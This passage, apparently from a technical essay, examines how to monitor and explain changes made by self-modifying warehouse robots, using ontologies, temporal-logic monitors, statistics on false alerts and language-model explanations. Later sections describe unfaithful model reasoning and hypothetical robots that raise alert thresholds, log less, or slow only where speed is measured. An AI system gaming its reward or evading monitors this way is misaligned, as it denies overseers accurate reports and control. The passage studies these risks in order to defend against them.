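Size is another concern. *Sys-Self, Systems That Know What They Are (Doing)* (Aguado, Rossi and Sanz, 2023) reports limits in OWL's expressiveness and scalability, based on its use in underwater, mining and mobile robots. The pipeline test needed only three functions and six designs, so its reaction times may not apply to a warehouse that adds thousands of facts per shift.

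These systems also mostly inform the robot itself. UX-1 has no real-time link to a human operator in a flooded mine, so it must choose a new configuration on its own. Its reasoner sends a message when no suitable design remains, which would be late for a warehouse supervisor. *ROSA* lets a user query past reconfigurations, but the robot doesn't use this function in normal operation. The experiments therefore support the first half of the warehouse's pipeline, from the monitor to the reasoner. They didn't test whether a person would understand the resulting alert or respond in time.

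### Why an emergency stop can't wait for the reasoner

At 1.1 m/s, robot 7 would reach a person 0.70 m ahead in 0.64 seconds. None of the ontology-based systems reacted that quickly.

The old speed would not be safe either if braking had to wait for the reasoner. At 0.6 m/s, the robot needs 0.18 m to brake, which leaves 0.52 m, or 0.87 seconds, to react. With UX-1's slower response of 1.81 seconds, it would need about 1.27 m to stop, almost twice the distance it can see. Of the ontology-based figures, only the 0.82-second average meets the limit, and an average doesn't guarantee that every reaction will be fast enough.

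The sensor that detects people should therefore trigger the brakes directly. The monitor's speed limit should also bypass the reasoner, because the robot might already be approaching the junction.

The alert can wait a little longer, because two seconds of reasoning make little difference if robot 7 uses the junction every five minutes and the supervisor takes three minutes to handle an alert. At two seconds per modification, the reasoner would be busy for about 27 minutes of an eight-hour shift. But if all 20 robots received a new learned model at once, the last classification would take 40 seconds to arrive. The reasoner should process such updates together or start with the robots closest to people.

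### Checking deadlines with temporal logic

The pipeline has deadlines of its own, and description logic handles time poorly. Temporal logic adds symbols for "always" and "within a certain time". Engineers could write the deadline for the speed limit as

G(checkFailed → F_[0,2] limitActive)

Here G means "always", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F_[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". If the stopping check fails at 10:42:00 and the limit isn't active by 10:42:02, the monitor reports a violation and can stop the robot. With a similar formula, the monitor could check whether the supervisor has answered an alert within 180 seconds.

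A temporal-logic monitor can check a condition like this very quickly because it mainly has to store the time of the oldest unresolved failure. Monitoring can take under 3.5 microseconds per event, as Kristensen and colleagues found for a very simple condition, although the monitoring language they tested isn't a temporal logic.

The weakness of such monitors is that each formula refers to particular signals. A formula about robot 7's stopping check doesn't cover the contact bumper on a newly bought forklift, so somebody has to write another one. The ontology can recognise the bumper as a safety function and determine which deadlines apply to it, and the monitor can then enforce them. It makes sense to use both in a warehouse with several kinds of robot.

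### How many alerts would be false

Few modifications are unsafe, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alerts. If p is the share of modifications that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe ones that the check detects, and f the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In the warehouse, p is 4/800, or 0.005. Suppose d is 95%:

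| Safe changes wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Total per shift | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 39.8 | About 44 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.0 | About 8 | 49% |

Forty-four alerts in a shift would be just within the acceptable alarm rate for process plants. But if each took three minutes, the supervisor would spend about two hours of the shift on false alerts. Because so few would be real, the supervisor might end up ignoring most of them, including the one about robot 7.

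Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would barely help with this, because still only about 9% of alerts would be real. The warehouse has to make the check flag fewer safe changes. It could keep its stored sight distances up to date, filter out sensor noise, or run a second check before interrupting the supervisor. A second check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors, as it would if both used the same wrong sight distance.

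### What a missed change costs

A check that detects 95% of unsafe changes misses an average of 0.2 per shift, or one every five shifts. Over 250 shifts, that is 50 missed changes.

The earlier figures put the loss from an unsafe change at 2,000 and the cost of restricting a robot at 20. If every alert leads to a restriction, the average cost per shift depends on the check as follows:

| Check | Missed changes | Restrictions | Total |
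|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 95% detected, 5% wrongly flagged | 400 | 872 | 1,272 |
| 95% detected, 0.5% wrongly flagged | 400 | 156 | 556 |
| 85% detected, 0.5% wrongly flagged | 1,200 | 148 | 1,348 |

Reducing false alerts is worthwhile if detection stays the same. But if it lowers detection to 85%, the warehouse does slightly worse than it did with 44 alerts a shift. The table leaves out the supervisor's time and the harm from ignored alerts, either of which could reverse that result. The warehouse could avoid part of this trade-off if the monitor restricted robots readily but interrupted the supervisor less often. A mistaken speed limit slows deliveries somewhat, but the monitor doesn't have to alert the supervisor if a second check clears the robot within seconds.

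### Grouping and suppressing alerts

If 20 robots receive the same faulty model and each alert takes three minutes to handle, separate alerts would keep the supervisor busy for an hour. One grouped alert could take a few minutes. The ontology can support grouping by linking each change to the component that caused it. The grouped alert should name the robot with the worst margin and let the supervisor open the full list of affected robots.

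Grouping can hide a robot that differs from the rest. If robot 12 is carrying a heavy load, it may need more distance to stop than the other 19. The HMI should raise a new alert if a robot with a worse margin joins the group or if the speed limit fails on any robot in the group.

Suppression reduces repeated alerts about the same problem. Suppose robot 7's speed at the junction varied between 0.99 and 1.01 m/s. Its margin would vary between about +0.01 and −0.01 m, and a simple rule would raise a new alert each time the margin fell below zero. If the first alert instead stayed open until the robot slowed to about 0.95 m/s, where the margin is +0.05 m, the supervisor would get only one.

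The robot should still log a suppressed alert, and the suppression should end as soon as the robot's settings change. Otherwise, a supervisor who had silenced an alert about version 212 might never hear that version 213 was worse.

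## Explanations in words and whether they match the robot

An engineer can write the alert about robot 7 in advance, leaving blanks for the speeds and distances. This works for changes that somebody expected. For other changes, a program has to write the sentences from the stored facts, and those sentences can be easy to read but wrong.

### From stored facts to sentences

Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, in *Knowledge Representation for Explainability in Collaborative Robotics and Adaptation*, describe ARE-OCRA, an algorithm that explains a robot's changes of plan and its collaborations with people. It uses facts from the OCRA ontology and works in four steps:

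1. It finds the event to explain, such as a change of plan.
2. It retrieves the facts that answer a set of questions about the event, such as which plan the robot abandoned and why.
3. It applies the level of abstraction that the user wants, which can be a plain list of facts, merged sentences or a filled-in definition.
4. It builds the text.

The plain list is for ontology experts who are looking for errors. Merging the facts into sentences takes four operations, which Olivares Alarcos (2024), in *Foundations of ontology-based explainable robots*, his doctoral thesis, describes in more detail. Here they are for robot 7:

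| Operation | What the program does | Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Casting | Turns facts round so that they use relations in the same direction | "margin212 is the margin of crossing212" becomes "crossing212 has margin margin212" |
| Clustering | Collects the facts about each subject | The kind of change goes with the behaviour it alters |
| Ordering | Puts the main event first, then the subjects with the most facts | change212 comes before crossing212 |
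| Grouping | Joins facts into sentences | "change212 is a speed change and alters crossing212" |

The text would end with "margin212 has value −0.125". Every statement matches a stored fact, but the supervisor would have to know that the number is in metres and that a negative margin means the robot can't stop in time.

The filled-in definition is easier to follow. OCRA has a plain-English definition of each concept, with tags marking where the program should insert facts. In an example from the researchers' tray-filling task, the robot arm stopped because of a high risk of hitting a person. The program inserted the arm, the risk, the old plan and the new plan into the definition of a plan adaptation, producing a sentence that gave the risk as the reason for the change.

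The definition includes the words "due to" regardless of which facts the program inserts. If the software had stored the wrong trigger, the sentence would still give it as the cause. The researchers had implemented only the step that builds the text, using facts they supplied, and hadn't yet tested the explanations on users.

### A small study with readers

For his thesis, Olivares Alarcos built a fuller system that stores events with their times and describes them at three levels of detail. The lowest level gives only the kind of event, the middle level adds everything directly linked to it, and the highest adds facts about those things.

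He showed 30 people a video of 12 events in which a person and a robot filled a tray, with a written description after each event. The descriptions came in three levels of detail, and ten people read each level. They imagined that they were training to work with the robot and rated the descriptions from 0 to 10 on relevance, understandability and three other qualities. All three levels averaged above 6.5, and the middle level did best overall.

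In answers to open questions, the share of participants who found the descriptions greatly helpful rose with the level of detail, from 50% to 70% to 80%. Yet 70% of those who read the longest descriptions would have preferred a summary. With ten people per group, the difference between 70% and 80% is one person. Nearly all the participants (93.3%) had a background in engineering, AI or robotics, so a warehouse supervisor might find the same texts harder to follow.

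The study also can't show whether such descriptions match what a robot does, because the facts didn't come from the robot's own software. Olivares Alarcos entered them by hand after recording the videos, to make sure they were right.

### Contrasting two plans

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The thesis therefore includes a second algorithm, ACXON, which describes the differences between two plans. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) give a later account of it in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*. ACXON collects facts about both plans, removes those the plans share, and joins the rest into sentences with words such as "while".

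In the paper's example, a person asks a robot for a drink. Fetching tea takes six tasks and 27 seconds, and fetching cola takes eight tasks and 59 seconds. The resulting text describes tea as the less demanding and better plan and gives the figures for both.

On 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions, ACXON needed about 91 facts per description at the highest level of detail, while describing each plan separately took about 306. Listening time fell from 13 minutes to just over 4, which is still far too long for a supervisor. At the lowest level of detail, the text became slightly longer because the older method had stated only that both things were plans. These are measurements of the text, and the thesis has no user study of contrastive explanations.

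Removing shared facts could be dangerous at the junction. At both 0.6 m/s and 1.1 m/s, Robot 7 can hit somebody walking towards it. If the software stored this fact for both versions with no time limits, as in the drinks example, ACXON would delete it. The supervisor would then read about a new danger at 1.1 m/s and might conclude that 0.6 m/s was safe.

The program also leaves out anything that nobody recorded. Like the warehouse ontology, it treats a missing fact as unknown. The text can mention that robot 7 has not been tested with people walking only if the software has stored that as a fact.

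A more surprising error could come from the rules for comparing plans. One plan counts as better only if it is better on every recorded quality. The built-in qualities are cost, duration and number of tasks, and lower is better for all three. Suppose an engineer adds stopping margin and copies the existing rule. The new crossing would then rate better on margin, because −0.125 is lower than 0.40, even though a larger margin is safer. It would also rate better on duration, at 3.0 seconds against 5.5. If those were the only two qualities, the program would report that the new crossing was better, and every step of its reasoning would follow from the rules.

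If the rule for margins were corrected, each crossing would be better on one quality, so the program would not rank one above the other. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues let users set their own criteria. For the warehouse, a negative margin should outweigh any amount of saved time.

### Three explanations of the junction change

A short explanation could appear next to robot 7 on the supervisor's map:

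> Robot 7's new speed at the blind junction is too fast for it to stop for a person. The monitor is holding it to 0.6 m/s.

A medium one adds the numbers and the reason:

> At 10:42, robot 7 raised its speed at the blind junction from 0.6 to 1.1 m/s because faster crossings had shortened delivery times. At 1.1 m/s it needs 0.83 m to stop but can see only 0.70 m ahead. The monitor is holding it to 0.6 m/s until an engineer corrects the setting.

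A contrastive one compares the two versions:

> At 0.6 m/s, robot 7 stops 0.40 m short of someone standing 0.70 m ahead. At 1.1 m/s, it hits that person at 0.5 m/s. The higher speed saves 2.5 seconds per crossing. At either speed, the robot could hit someone walking towards it.

The contrastive version would suit a supervisor who wonders why a robot that crossed safely all morning is now a problem. Its last sentence isn't a contrast, so a designer would have to add it.

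### What language models add

Language models can make these texts much shorter. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs of a task in which a person and a robot inspected cases for solid-state drives. ACXON compared every pair of runs, producing 153 descriptions at each level of detail. The researchers then prompted gpt-oss:20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, to shorten and simplify each one while keeping its meaning.

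The table gives averages. Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier text. Similarity measures how much wording the original and rewritten texts share, with a maximum of 1.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
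| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

The model made the longest texts 93% shorter and much easier to read. One rewrite failed, as it was 941 words long and harder to read than the original. When the researchers asked for even shorter versions, the model cut the most detailed explanations by about another half, to 61 words, and similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues conclude that the rewriting preserves the meaning, but their measure can't establish that. They counted how often each word occurs in the two texts and calculated

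S = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the count of word i in the original and bᵢ its count in the new text. Word order plays no part. "The old speed is safe and the new speed is unsafe" gets a perfect score of 1 against "The new speed is safe and the old speed is unsafe".

The calculation also skips very common words. If the researchers used their software library's standard English list, those words include "not", so removing "not" from "not safe" wouldn't change a text's score.

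Nobody in the study counted false statements, so it doesn't show how often the model added something that the robot's data didn't support. Even if a check of all 153 explanations at one level had found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 2% by the 3/n rule. At 800 change records per shift, that would be up to about 16 false explanations. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the 153 explanations came from only 18 runs.

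The closest thing to an error rate comes from the system by Seidita and colleagues, which in 50 queries never reported having a fact that it hadn't stored. But those queries tested whether it could retrieve stored facts, and explaining a change in a robot's behaviour is harder. Other recent systems that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues review give a language model the robot's logs, its memories of past events or information from several of its software modules. Better data should reduce invented statements, but it can't rule them out.

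A program could check each explanation against the change record before the supervisor sees it. Checking that every number in the explanation occurs in the record is easy and would catch an invented speed. It wouldn't catch an explanation that swapped the old and new speeds. The program therefore also has to check which version each number belongs to, which is difficult when the explanation is written in free-flowing sentences.

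For alerts, fixed sentences with blanks to fill in are the better choice. The language model in the study took 10 to 20 seconds per explanation by the researchers' informal measurements, which is too slow to warn of an imminent collision, and such a warning doesn't need polished wording. A language model would be more useful afterwards, when the supervisor wants to ask questions the designers didn't anticipate.

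### Changes that the ontology has no word for

Checking a text against the record helps only if the record is right. Suppose robots 3, 7 and 9 learn to cross the junction close behind one another. The warehouse ontology has concepts for changes of speed, braking and route, but none for driving in a convoy. A translation program that always picks the nearest concept might record a change of route. The supervisor would then read that the three robots had changed their routes, which is roughly true but omits that a picker can no longer step between the robots.

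The remedy is an "unclassified change" category for any change that doesn't clearly fit an existing concept. The explanation should then describe what the software measured, such as a gap of 0.4 m between robots, and state that nobody has assessed the change.

This category catches changes that fit no concept, but it misses those that seem to fit the wrong one. If 5% of the 800 modifications ended up there, the supervisor would get 40 unclassified changes per shift, which is almost the maximum acceptable number of alerts. Most of them should go to the maintenance engineer instead, but the supervisor needs to hear immediately about any that could affect speed, braking or the detection of people.

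### Symbols that change their meaning

An ontology uses symbols such as "person present", so a program has to convert a neural network's numerical output into those symbols. Suppose robot 7's vision network scores each camera image from 0 to 1, and the program records a person whenever the score exceeds 0.8. After further training, the network might score images of the same people at around 0.7. The supervisor's screen would then show an aisle as empty while a picker was standing in it, even though nobody had changed the program or the ontology.

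Engineers can detect this by re-testing the conversion after every update to the network, using recordings in which people have marked what is there. Passing this test doesn't rule out occasional misses, and the recordings go out of date, for example when the pickers get new uniforms. The network must never train on these recordings, because it could then do well on the test but badly in the aisle.

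A symbol's meaning can also change in software that doesn't use a neural network. In the drive-inspection study, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues had the software label each run as typical or atypical. A value counts as typical if it lies within the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the recorded values.

Suppose the warehouse used this method for robot 7's speed, with 40 recorded crossings at 0.6 m/s and no monitor to stop the robot from crossing at 1.1 m/s. For the first 18 fast crossings, the software would label the new speed atypical. From the 19th, it would label both speeds typical, because neither speed alone would account for 68% of the crossings. From the 85th, it would label only the dangerous speed typical. At one crossing every five minutes, the "atypical" warning for the new speed would disappear after about an hour and a half.

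The warehouse can prevent this by calculating the range once, from crossings by the version that the manufacturer assessed, and keeping it fixed. But harmless changes will eventually fall outside a fixed range and be marked as atypical, and somebody then has to decide whether to approve a new range.

### Reasons invented afterwards

An explanation can also fit all the recorded facts but give the wrong cause. Robot 7's learning component ignores people in the aisle when it chooses a speed. If the robot raised its speed on a quiet morning, a language model might still write that it did so because the aisle was empty, and the supervisor might wrongly infer that the robot would slow down when people arrived.

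Language models also give incomplete accounts of their own reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and they were answering test questions, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. But the results show that a model can write fluent reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

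Engineers can test a stated reason by checking whether the robot behaves as it predicts. If robot 7 sped up because the aisle was empty, it should slow down in a simulation with a busy aisle. If it still crosses at 1.1 m/s, the explanation is false. But a false reason can pass this test if it predicts the same behaviour as the true one. For example, if the aisle is always quiet before 11:00, tests based on morning recordings can't distinguish "because it was empty" from "because it was early".

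The robot can sometimes show its behaviour instead of giving a reason. Habibian and colleagues discuss a robot that has learned to pick up a chair leg but isn't sure where to put it. It can show its teacher two movements that reach for the leg in the same way and then go to different places, which shows what it has and hasn't learned. For robot 7, a three-second animation of the crossing with a person 0.70 m ahead would make the danger obvious. But the supervisor would still learn nothing about scenes the designer didn't choose to show.

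### Changes to the software that reports changes

A modification can alter the robot's reporting software. A robot that writes its own code might reduce the load on its processor by logging only every tenth change. Another robot might have a learning component that gets a higher score for faster deliveries and can adjust the threshold for alerts. Alerts lead to restrictions, which slow deliveries, so training would favour a higher threshold even if the component had no concept of hiding anything.

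The same risk arises when one model both controls the robot and explains its behaviour. Kube and colleagues list explaining failures as a possible ability of models that combine planning and control. Retraining such a model could change the robot's behaviour and the explanation of it at once, and if the new behaviour is wrong, the new explanation might still match it perfectly.

The runtime monitor should therefore run on hardware that the learning component can't write to, and it should measure the robot's speed itself. It should also keep its own log. One way to protect the log is to give each record a code that depends on the record before it:

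hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its code, and H is a function chosen so that finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. If someone later changed the speed in record 212, its code and all the codes after it would no longer match. The warehouse also has to store some of the codes elsewhere, because anyone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all.

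This protects records only after the monitor has written them. If the speed sensor is faulty, the log will preserve the wrong speed. The robot can also learn behavior that the monitor misses, even if it can't modify the monitor. If the monitor measured speed only at the entrance to the junction, training for faster deliveries could produce a robot that slowed down there and sped up right after, like a driver passing a speed camera. Measuring speed continuously closes this particular gap.

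Somebody must also be able to update the monitor when the shelving moves or the manufacturer finds an error. Those updates should need approval from a person who isn't responsible for delivery times.

### How ready current robot models are

The survey by Kube and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far robot foundation models are from meeting such requirements. The researchers derived 149 criteria from 11 themes in industrial users' needs. Scoring all 324 models took 48,276 decisions, too many for people to make, so they used a language model with a conservative procedure and compared its decisions with those of experts.

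Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well on a few themes and poorly on the rest. The researchers conclude that industrial use depends on systems that people can audit and that are built to meet requirements such as safety and real-time operation.

This overall result doesn't measure how many models give transparent reasons for safety decisions or keep safety logs. A high-scoring model may do neither, because its points may come from other themes. If 1% of the scoring decisions were wrong, there would be about 480 errors, which would hardly affect the overall result but could easily change one model's result on one criterion. A survey of this kind can establish only that developers describe a safety log, and finding out whether the log matches the robot requires testing the robot.

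### Whether robots should have to give reasons

Some people would rather exclude learning methods that nobody can explain than rely on explanations that may be false. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that a simple explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the model, it could replace the model. She suggests barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The TNO team was willing to go further and keep some forms of machine learning out of factories for now.

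Alex John London (2019), by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that people should ask for evidence that a system works reliably and worry less about its reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often gone wrong by trusting a plausible theory over a careful trial.

London's comparison with aspirin is weaker for a self-modifying robot, because aspirin stays the same after the trial. Supervisors who accept the robot's tested behaviour without an explanation therefore have to repeat the tests after every change that could affect safety, and each round covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

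But readable software isn't necessarily safe either, as robot 7's speed setting shows. For some tasks, such as recognising people in camera images, there may also be no interpretable method that works as well as a neural network. Rudin's rule would allow the network in that case.

The disagreement is mainly about how well tests can cover the situations a robot will meet. Engineers can calculate and test whether robot 7 stops within 0.70 m, and knowing the reason adds little to the result. Reasons matter more where nobody knows what to test. For example, an engineer who learned that the component sets speeds without accounting for sight lines would know to check every other blind corner in the warehouse.

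It therefore makes sense to decide for each component whether to use an opaque network. Such a network has no obvious advantage in choosing a speed for a junction, so the warehouse should use a table of speeds that an engineer can read and check. It can use a network to recognise people, provided that engineers re-test the network after each update and a separate sensor can trigger the brakes.
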